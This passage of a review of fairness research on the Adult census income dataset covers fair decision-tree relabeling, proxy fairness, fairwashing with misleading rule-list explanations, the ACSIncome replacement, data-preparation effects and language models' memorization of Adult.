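| Gap removed by switching | 6.0 points | 1.5 points |

Leaf A is the better one to switch because switching it removes six points of gap for each point of accuracy lost, while switching leaf B removes less than one. Finding the set of leaves that brings the gap under a limit with the least loss of accuracy is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one packs a bag with the most valuable items that fit. A simple approximation is to switch leaves in order of gap removed per point of accuracy lost, starting with the highest.

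The relabeled tree is no larger than the original, and may be smaller if two neighboring leaves now make the same prediction. But some leaves no longer predict the most common outcome for the people in them. Leaf A, for example, would predict "not above" for a group in which 60% are above the line.

Kamiran and colleagues also changed how the tree chooses its questions. Ordinary programs choose questions that separate high incomes from low ones. Theirs also measures how well a question separates the sensitive groups, and combines the two scores by taking their difference, ratio or sum. The difference and ratio favor questions whose answers are only weakly related to sex. The sum instead rewards questions that separate men from women. This makes sense when combined with relabeling, because switching a leaf that contains mostly one sex removes more of the gap for each person affected.

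Kamiran and coauthors report less discrimination than with earlier methods and little loss of accuracy. *Techniques for Discrimination-Free Predictive Models*, an overview chapter by Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy, describes the goal as predictions that are uncorrelated with the sensitive attribute. It gives an example close to Adult's task, a gender-neutral model that predicts whether a bank's client has a high income.

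Changing the questions may not be enough by itself. FAHT, a 2019 tree program, multiplies a question's accuracy gain by its fairness gain. According to Aïvodji and colleagues, it reached 81.8% accuracy on Adult with a demographic parity gap of 16 points. The constrained logistic regression had a gap of 7.3 points at the same accuracy. FAHT was designed for streaming data, which may put it at a disadvantage.

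### Does fairness for sex carry over to race?

All the limits so far apply to sex. If making a model fairer to women also made it fairer to racial minorities, one limit might be enough, as Le Quy and colleagues suggested based on their network of dependencies. Gupta, Cotter and colleagues (2018) tested this on Adult in *Proxy Fairness*, a study of what to do when the relevant groups have not been recorded.

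They removed sex and race from the inputs of a classifier, trained it, and then adjusted its scores:

adjusted score = original score + a constant for the person's group

They chose the constants to reduce one of two errors. The *coverage error* is the difference between the share of a group predicted to be "above" and the share that actually is. The *equal opportunity error* is the difference between the share of a group's high earners whom the model finds and the share of all high earners whom it finds. They averaged each error over the groups. The table gives the errors on test records in percentage points, and each pair of columns uses the constants chosen to reduce the error shown in that pair.

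| Scores adjusted by | Coverage error, sex | Coverage error, race | Equal opportunity error, sex | Equal opportunity error, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.82 | 3.73 | 6.04 | 8.66 |
| Sex | 0.48 | 2.23 | 0.43 | 8.53 |
| Race | 1.47 | 2.14 | 5.58 | 4.71 |

Adjusting by sex cut the coverage error for race by 40%, almost as much as adjusting by race did. It reduced the equal opportunity error for race by less than 2%, and on the training records that error rose from 6.06 to 7.66.

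The improvement in coverage may have little to do with any link between sex and race. Models trained on Adult often predict too few high incomes in every group, as Cunningham and Delany's random forest did for both men and women. If this classifier did the same, adjusting by sex would have raised nearly everyone's score and moved most racial groups closer to their true shares. A single constant for everybody might have worked just as well, but Gupta and colleagues did not try one. When they chose the constants for accuracy instead of fairness, coverage did not improve, so the extra constants alone do not explain the gain.

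A general rise in scores would improve equal opportunity much less, because the model would find more high earners in every group and the differences between groups could remain. Gupta and colleagues suspect that equal opportunity is more fragile because it depends on how labels are distributed within each group.

Even the direct adjustment by race, which reduced the error on training records to 0.60 points, left an error of 4.71 points on test records. The error is an average that gives all five racial categories equal weight, and the smallest categories have so few high earners that constants fitted to the training records may not suit the test records.

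Accuracy fell from 85.8% to 85.2% in every case. Gupta and colleagues list the same accuracies for both goals, although the goals require different constants, so one set of figures may be a copying error. Their method also requires each person's sex or race for every prediction, so the model depends directly on that information. None of the fair rule lists or rule sets for Adult comes with figures for race, so the evidence on whether their fairness extends to race is indirect.

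### How to explain an unfair model with fair rules

Suppose a company makes decisions with an opaque model, and a group of people it turned down sue and demand an explanation. The company gives them a short rule list that agrees with the model about most of them but shows a much smaller gap between men and women. *Fairwashing* introduced this scenario and gave the practice its name. It warns that European data protection law calls for explanations of automated decisions without defining what makes an explanation valid.

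To show that the danger is real, they wrote a program called LaundryML. It searches for rule lists with a low value of

(1 − β) × share of people for whom the list and the model disagree + β × demographic parity gap of the list + λ × number of rules

The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets how much a fair appearance matters compared with a close imitation. LaundryML's objective is very similar to FairCORELS's, but it penalizes the gap instead of limiting it. More importantly, LaundryML measures the list's errors against the opaque model's predictions, while FairCORELS measures them against people's true incomes.

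LaundryML produces many rule lists for the company to choose from. It uses CORELS to find the best list, then removes one of that list's conditions from the pool of candidates and searches again. It repeats this for the list's other conditions and for the new lists. On Adult, it used 28 candidate conditions and produced 50 lists for each of 12 combinations of β and λ.

The opaque model was a random forest with a gap of 13 percentage points and an accuracy of 84.3% on the people demanding an explanation. From the lists with at most half that gap, the researchers chose the one with the highest *fidelity*, the share of people for whom the list and the model agree. That list had a fidelity of 90.8% and a gap of 5.8 points. A program that ranks features by their influence on predictions placed being male second for the forest and last for the rule list.

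A fidelity of 90.8% is less impressive than it sounds. If the forest predicted "above" for about a fifth of people, as a similar forest did, a list that always answered "not above" would have a fidelity of about 80% and no gap at all. The chosen list also disagrees with the forest about one person in eleven, which leaves plenty of room to change the gap:

largest possible difference between the two gaps = (1 − fidelity) / share of the smaller group

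A list with 90.8% fidelity disagrees with the model about 9.2% of people. Women are a third of Adult, so if those people were all women, the list's gap could be almost 28 points smaller or larger than the model's. Disagreement about only some 2% of people, again all women, would be enough to halve a gap of 13 points. High fidelity is therefore very weak evidence that an explanation's gap matches the model's.

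The researchers also produced separate explanations for 2,634 women whom the forest had predicted to be "not above". Each explanation was a rule list that had to give the woman the same answer as the forest and have a small gap among the people most similar to her. With β at 0.9, they found a list with no gap for every woman. This was easy, because a list that predicts "not above" for everyone agrees with the forest about each of these women and treats all groups equally. The result is therefore a stronger argument against accepting explanations of single decisions than for the program's skill.

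### How common is the risk, and can anyone detect it?

In the 2019 experiments, the chosen lists tended to match the opaque model slightly less well on new people. This suggested that an investigator could catch a dishonest company by waiting for more people to complain and checking whether the old explanation still fits their cases.

Two years later, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) tested this idea on four datasets, with four kinds of opaque model and four measures of fairness. The explanations were logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees. For each combination, the researchers tried 300 limits on the explanation's gap and recorded the highest fidelity they could reach under each limit. They repeated everything with ten random divisions of the data.

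On Adult, the opaque models had demographic parity gaps of 16 to 17 points. On all four fairness measures, logistic regressions with less than half the gap of the model they explained still had a fidelity above 92%, hardly lower than that of explanations with no fairness limit. These figures are for logistic regression with 40 yes-or-no inputs, which is harder to read than a five-rule list, so they don't show how well a short list would do.

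The dishonest explanations matched the model's predictions for new people about as well as for the people they were made for. An explanation made for one opaque model also matched other models' predictions about as well, so a company could update its model and keep the old explanation. Aïvodji and colleagues conclude that a change in fidelity is not a workable sign of fairwashing, or is at least very difficult to use as one.

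They propose measuring the risk instead. An auditor sets a minimum fidelity, such as 92%, and calculates the smallest and largest gaps possible among explanations that meet it. If the range is wide, the company could have picked an explanation with almost any gap, so the gap it reports is worthless as evidence. The range shows how much room the company had to deceive, but not whether it did.

A more direct check is to measure the gap in the model's own decisions. An auditor who could run the model on people whose sex is known would have found the 13-point gap immediately. Fairwashing works on people who see only the explanation. That usually includes rejected applicants, and it also includes regulators without access to the model or without data on sex and race.

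### Using the readable model for the decision itself

If the rule list makes the decisions, there is no hidden model for it to misrepresent. Aïvodji and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer models that are readable by design when the stakes are high. Cynthia Rudin, one of the developers of CORELS, had made the same case in her 2018 paper "Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions". The argument is strong on Adult, because readable models are only slightly less accurate than opaque ones and FairCORELS can reduce their gaps between groups.

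The reply depends on the company using the rules it publishes. If it decided with something else, outsiders would again have to compare explanations with decisions. That comparison is at least simpler with a rule list, because a list that makes the decisions should agree with them every time. One person who matches an "above" rule and gets "not above" is enough to prove a discrepancy, while a company that claims only 91% fidelity can dismiss the same case as an approximation error.

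Rules that accurately describe how a model decides can also be unfair through proxies, and reading them may not reveal this. A reader can see that the unrestricted FairCORELS list rejects single people without large capital gains, but needs data on who is single to know that this affects women more.

A company can also choose which fairness measure to report. In that one list, the gap between men and women is 0.7 points for false positives, 1.3 points for high earners found, 9.1 points for "above" predictions and 26.5 points for how often those predictions are correct. All four figures are accurate, so a company could truthfully publish only the first two and make the list look almost perfectly fair. It could also search through many equally accurate lists for the one that scores best on its preferred measure. FairCORELS would do this search, and the resulting list would be fairer by that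 measure but not necessarily by the others.

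## Do findings on Adult hold for other data?

Findings from Adult about sex and marriage probably do not hold for other data, because they depend on how few wives Adult includes. Findings about fairness methods hold only in part. How much a method reduces accuracy, and which method looks best, change with the income threshold, the state and the way researchers prepare the data. The census data meant to replace Adult does not record capital gains, so the shortest rules that programs learn from Adult have no counterpart there.

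### Moving the $50,000 line

Ding and colleagues argue that $50,000 is an extreme threshold. They put the median US income in 1994 at $26,000 and say that $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. These percentiles match the share of each group labeled "not above" in Adult, so they seem to describe the people who passed the donors' filter, not all Americans.

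A logistic regression trained on Adult was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% accurate for Black people and 92.7% accurate for women. This is unusual, because models are often less accurate for disadvantaged groups. It happens here because the $50,000 income threshold is so high that always predicting "not above" is right for nearly nine in ten people in each group. The figure for men in the table is calculated from the other figures.

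| Group | Always "not above" | Logistic regression | Share of the baseline's errors avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85% | 37% |
| Men | 70% | about 81% | 38% |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 33% |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 28% |

Measured against the baseline, the model does worst for Black people, although its accuracy for them is well above average.

To see how much the line matters, Ding and colleagues used their reconstruction of Adult, which includes income in dollars. They moved the threshold in steps from about $6,000 to $70,000, relabeled everyone each time, and trained a gradient-boosted model. They then applied three methods for closing the demographic parity gap:

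- Learning fair representations (LFR), the method that Zemel and colleagues popularized on Adult, changes the data before training.
- A method by Agarwal and colleagues changes the training itself, by retraining the model repeatedly with different penalties for its errors.
- A method by Hardt and colleagues leaves the model alone and gives each group its own cutoff score.

Both the model's accuracy and its gaps varied substantially with the income threshold. Closing either the demographic parity gap or the equal opportunity gap reduced accuracy much more at a threshold near $25,000 than at one near $50,000. One likely reason is that the share of people above the threshold differs most between two groups when the threshold lies between their typical incomes. At the extremes, nearly everyone or nearly no one is above it. The more the groups' shares differ, the more errors a fair model has to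 make.

The income threshold also changed the trade-off between the two fairness measures. When Agarwal and colleagues' method enforced demographic parity, the equal opportunity gap grew steadily as the threshold rose. Few people earned more than the high thresholds, so the gap was uncertain there and the methods were hard to compare.

Ding and colleagues chose the settings for LFR at the $50,000 threshold, which may have made it perform worse at other thresholds. They ran Agarwal and colleagues' method with its default settings, so the choice of settings at $50,000 does not explain that method's results. A claim that fairness reduces accuracy only slightly on Adult therefore depends partly on the $50,000 threshold.

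### ACSIncome, the proposed replacement

Ding and colleagues built ACSIncome from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. US law requires people to answer it. As in Adult, the task is to predict whether a person's income is above $50,000. The data covers people over 16 who usually worked at least an hour a week and had an income of more than $100.

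This filter and the label both use each person's own total income, whereas Adult's filter used adjusted gross income. A working wife therefore stays in the data, and her salary no longer counts toward her husband's label.

| | Adult | ACSIncome, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48,842 | 1,664,500 |
| Features | 14 | 10 |
| Share above $50,000 | 24% | 37% |
| Always "not above" | 76.1% | 63.1% |
| Logistic regression | 85% | 77.1% |
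| Gradient boosting | 86.4% (on the reconstruction) | 79.7% |

Accuracy is lower on ACSIncome mainly because the baseline is lower. Wages and prices rose between 1994 and 2018, so $50,000 became a more ordinary income. Gradient boosting avoids about 45% of the baseline's errors on ACSIncome and about 43% on the reconstruction of Adult, so the two tasks are about equally predictable by this measure.

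ACSIncome's ten features are age, type of employer, schooling, marital status, occupation, place of birth, relationship, weekly hours, sex and race. It does not include capital gains or losses. All seven of Aïvodji and colleagues' rule lists for Adult use capital gains, so a program would have to find different rules on ACSIncome, though it could still use marriage, education and hours. Occupation has hundreds of codes in ACSIncome, compared with 14 categories in Adult, so someone would have to group them before a short rule could use them.

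### Does marriage still reveal a person's sex?

The relationship column in ACSIncome has one code, "Husband/wife", for the spouse of the household's reference person, and another for the reference person. These codes may still be a weak clue to sex if couples more often list the husband first, but they cannot identify anyone's sex as "Husband" and "Wife" do in Adult.

Marital status should also be a much weaker proxy for sex in ACSIncome. In Adult, only 11% of the people who are married and living with a civilian spouse are women. None of the studies covered here reports this share for ACSIncome, but it is probably a little under half, because the dataset's filter treats husbands and wives alike and somewhat fewer wives than husbands have jobs. If so, the one-line rule that predicts "above" for married people would have a demographic parity gap of only a few points on ACSIncome, compared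 with 46 points on Adult.

The income gap between men and women would not necessarily shrink with it. ACSIncome resembles the earlier estimate that restored the missing wives and used individual incomes as labels. In that estimate, the gap stayed near 20 points but was mostly a direct effect of sex. Deleting the sex column might therefore change a model's predictions noticeably, though this has yet to be tested on ACSIncome. Deleting it did change predictions noticeably on the Dutch census data, but changed almost nothing on Adult.

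### Results across states and years

Ding and colleagues provide ACSIncome for all 50 states and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018, a total of 255 datasets. They found that the same fairness method can work well in one state and poorly in another. LFR reduced the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Setting separate cutoffs for each group lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by close to 5% in others.

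Models also transferred unpredictably between states. When a model was trained in one state and tested in the other 49, its accuracy and the gap between racial groups could each rise or fall. A model that satisfied demographic parity in its training state often violated it in others. Results varied less over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 was slightly less accurate on 2018 data, but the racial gap hardly changed, with or without a fairness method.

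The results also depend on whether researchers apply a method to the whole country or to each state separately. The table shows the gap between White and Black people in percentage points.

| Method | National: accuracy | National: gap | By state: accuracy | By state: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.7% | 17.7 | 82.8% | 16.9 |
| LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| Separate cutoffs | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

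Nationally, LFR lowers accuracy by three points and removes about one point of the gap, while separate cutoffs lower accuracy by 2.5 points and remove nearly all of the gap. However, separate cutoffs require knowing each person's race at the time of the prediction, which the law may forbid.

More data from a later decade did not reduce the equal opportunity gap either. In the reconstruction of Adult, gradient boosting correctly identified 58.0% of White high earners and 46.5% of Black ones, a gap of 11.5 points. In ACSIncome for 2018, the figures were 66.5% and 51.7%, a gap of 14.8 points. This comparison does not isolate the effect of more and newer data, though, because $50,000 was a much less extreme threshold in 2018, and Ding and colleagues' experiment shows that the threshold affects such gaps.

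### How preparing the data changes the results

Some differences in how researchers prepare Adult matter little. *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (2019) compares a version that keeps records with missing values to one that drops them. In the full version's training labels, the share of high earners is 19.6 points higher among men than among women. In the reduced version, women make up 32.4% of the people and 14.8% of the high earners, and *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) reports that 24.9% of the training records belong to high earners. Together, these figures imply a gap of about 20.0 points.

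The two versions also code categories differently. One turns each category into a whole number, and the other gives each category its own yes-or-no column. This can change which rules a tree finds, because a question about whole numbers can only separate low numbers from high ones. Datta and colleagues' tree could probably isolate husbands in one question only because "Husband" comes first alphabetically, which would give it the lowest number.

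Merging categories can hide a proxy for race. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) benchmarks fairness methods on artificial records that protect people's privacy. It replaces each country in Adult with its continent and reduces race to White or other. People from Haiti and Jamaica, who are nearly all Black, then share a category with everyone born in the United States. A model trained on this table can still use birthplace to single out people from Asia, but not people from Haiti or Jamaica.

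A filter can have a larger effect than any of these choices. *Smallset Timelines* (2022) compares four ways of preparing census income data for three states. Two versions used the same $36,000 threshold but different filters, and the share of women in California above the threshold was 43.8% in one and 29.4% in the other. The demographic parity results differed significantly among the four versions in California, but not in Connecticut or Utah.

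Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, measured how choices about the way a dataset is used affect comparisons between models. They used a dataset of a Portuguese bank's marketing calls, which nine papers had used in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by fairness. The performance rankings were similar across versions, with an average correlation of 0.75. The fairness rankings had an average correlation of 0.04, so a model's fairness rank in one version gave almost no information about its fairness rank in another.

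Part of this instability is unsurprising, because some versions treat age as the sensitive attribute and others use job or marital status. A model that is fair by age may not be fair by marital status. Studies of Adult mostly use sex, so their rankings may be steadier. But readers often cannot check how researchers prepared the data. Of the 262 prediction experiments that Simson and his coauthors reviewed, 98 lacked the information needed to reconstruct the features, and readers had to guess the features in another 34.

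*FFB* (2023), another benchmark, attributes the conflicting results in published comparisons to inconsistent data preparation and training and test splits. *FairPrep* (2019) suggests that untuned baseline models are another cause. In many of its experiments, tuning made models more accurate, and their fairness varied less between splits.

### Fairness methods on many datasets

Adult is a poor guide to which fairness method will work best elsewhere. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) collected 44 datasets and tested seven methods on 136 combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. They trained 5,440 models, running each method and a baseline on five random splits of each combination. Some methods, including LFR, tended to rank well, but none was consistently best. Many scores were within 0.01 of the baseline, so the methods often had almost no effect.

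They then looked for properties of a dataset that predict how well each method works. One of the most influential for every method was how accurately the other features predict the sensitive attribute. In Adult, the other features predict sex with about 85% accuracy, and a column that identifies husbands and wives helps greatly. Many datasets have no such column, which is a reason to doubt that a ranking of methods on Adult will hold for them.

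In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested separate cutoffs for each group on eight tasks, including lending, health care and school grades. The method helped in 9 of the 14 cases where the demographic parity gap was above 20 points, but made things worse in three of the four where it was below five. The five failures among the large gaps all reversed when Narla either ignored very small groups or chose the cutoffs on records the model had not trained on. There are few cases, and two of the eight tasks use the same law school data, but the pattern suggests that a method that works on Adult, which has a large gap, could do harm where the gap is small.

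### What language models remember of Adult

Adult has been online since 1996, so a language model may have been trained on it before being tested on it. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) checked this for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both could continue the file word for word from its first rows, which many tutorials print, but not from a random place in the file, and neither could fill in a missing value that was nearly unique to one person. Four of the five open models they tested had also memorized the first rows, and none showed signs of having memorized random ones.

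A paper posted a month earlier under the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), had GPT-3.5 generate new records for Adult. None was an exact copy, but on average a generated record shared 13.3 of its 15 values with the closest real one. This overlap is not strong evidence of memorization, because so many people in Adult have the same common values that real records share an average of 12.7 with their own closest match.

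Bordt and colleagues then gave each model 20 labeled examples and asked it to predict other people's incomes. They did this in four formats, on Adult and on an ACSIncome dataset from 2022 that was not online before that year. The table shows accuracy.

| Format | Adult: GPT-3.5 | Adult: GPT-4 | ACSIncome: GPT-3.5 | ACSIncome: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78% | 81% | 78% | 78% |
| Some digits changed | 78% | 81% | 77% | 78% |
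| Columns and values reworded | 75% | 79% | 77% | 77% |
| Names removed, numbers rescaled | 70% | 63% | 59% | 57% |

If the models had looked up memorized records, changing digits should have lowered their accuracy. GPT-4 can reproduce the Titanic passenger data row by row, and changing digits there lowered its accuracy from 96% to 82%. On Adult it made no difference. Rewording the column names lowered accuracy by two or three points on Adult and at most one on ACSIncome, but each figure has a standard error of about one point, so this is weak evidence of memorization. Removing the column names lowered accuracy far more on both datasets. The models seem to rely mostly on general knowledge about who earns a lot, which also works on data they have not seen.

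Newer work uses more sensitive tests. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) asked models multiple-choice questions, such as which of five sets of values completes a record or which of five records is real. On Adult, the earlier word-for-word tests detected no sign of prior knowledge in the open models tested, but the multiple-choice questions detected it in all six models for which the paper lists results.

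However, Silvestri and colleagues set a low threshold, counting a model as contaminated if it does significantly better than random guessing. A model that had never seen Adult could still infer that a "Husband" is male and that most people have no capital gains. They chose unusual records to make such guessing harder, and they treat beating smarter guessing strategies as stronger evidence, but they did not measure how much prior knowledge raises a model's score. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (November 2026), a paper on how language models correct errors in tables, still describes the signs of memorization in Adult as concentrated in the column names and first rows.

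Tests of language models on tables also often omit aRelevant baseline, the score from always predicting the most common answer. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (Gorla and Puduppully, 2026) reexamined Tabula-8B, a model trained on millions of tables, and found that it beat this baseline by a median of only 2.5 points on 64 yes-or-no tasks. None of the five papers on such models that it surveyed reported the comparison. The baseline matters on Adult, where GPT-4's 81% is only about five points better than always predicting "not above". GPT-4's 78% on ACSIncome is a better result, because the most common answer was right for only 63% of people in 2018 and probably fewer in 2022.

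Gorla and Puduppully also warn that searching training data for exact copies is not enough, since the same records can appear under different column names. The warning applies to Adult because it circulates in several versions.

When a language model writes the rules, as in Kumar and colleagues' CLIPPER, renaming the columns can't show whether the model relies on memorized conclusions about Adult or on legitimate general knowledge, because it keeps the model from using either. A better test would use survey data newer than the model. The 2022 data may be too old for current models, but the Census Bureau regularly publishes a new year of the survey.

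### Should researchers retire Adult?

The main argument for keeping Adult is that hundreds of papers report results on it, so researchers can compare a new rule learner's accuracy with earlier results. These comparisons are less useful than they appear, because data preparation varied from paper to paper and was often not explained. A careful researcher has to rerun the older methods anyway, and could also run them on ACSIncome.

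Familiarity is a better reason to use Adult than it used to be, because researchers now know where the data came from and can look for its faults, which is not true of most datasets. Adult's size also suits programs that search for a provably optimal rule list, although the ACSIncome data for a single state would work too. Most of ACSIncome's features are as easy to understand as Adult's, apart from the long lists of occupations and birthplaces.

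Ding and colleagues criticize Adult for its age, thin documentation, outdated categories and extreme income threshold. Fabris and colleagues agree that the threshold may produce some of the published results, and they caution against drawing broad conclusions from Adult alone. The missing wives and simulated capital gains matter more when reading the rules a program learns than when comparing two programs' accuracy.

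ACSIncome has the same contrived task as Adult, predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000. It also covers only the United States, which already supplies nearly 60% of the datasets that Simson and colleagues collected in 2025. Ding and colleagues present it as a benchmark for algorithms, not as a way to study inequality. ACSIncome is still the better choice for any claim about sex or marriage, because it keeps both spouses and labels each with their own income. Adult remains reasonable for checking that a new program works and for reproducing older results.

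Some work from 2025 and 2026 replaces Adult, and some still uses it. Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* page tells users that Ding and colleagues intend their data to replace Adult, and Narla uses their data "in place of the smaller and methodologically critiqued Adult Income benchmark". But *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), which introduces software for comparing fairness methods on several datasets, reports its comparison of trained models only for Adult, citing lack of space. *Where to Intervene?* also includes Adult.

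Sharma acknowledges Adult's shortcomings but uses it because Weerts and colleagues had used it to illustrate proxies. Sharma also uses the 2018 ACSIncome data for California, and flags low schooling there as a proxy for the racial category "some other race". People in this category make up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high school diploma.

No level of education was a proxy for any group in Adult, but Sharma used a stricter test there, with a Bayes factor of 19 instead of 3. At 19, the threshold in California would be about 72%, and no level of education would count as a proxy there either. The two results therefore don't show that education reveals more about race in the newer data. Testing that would require applying the same test to both datasets.
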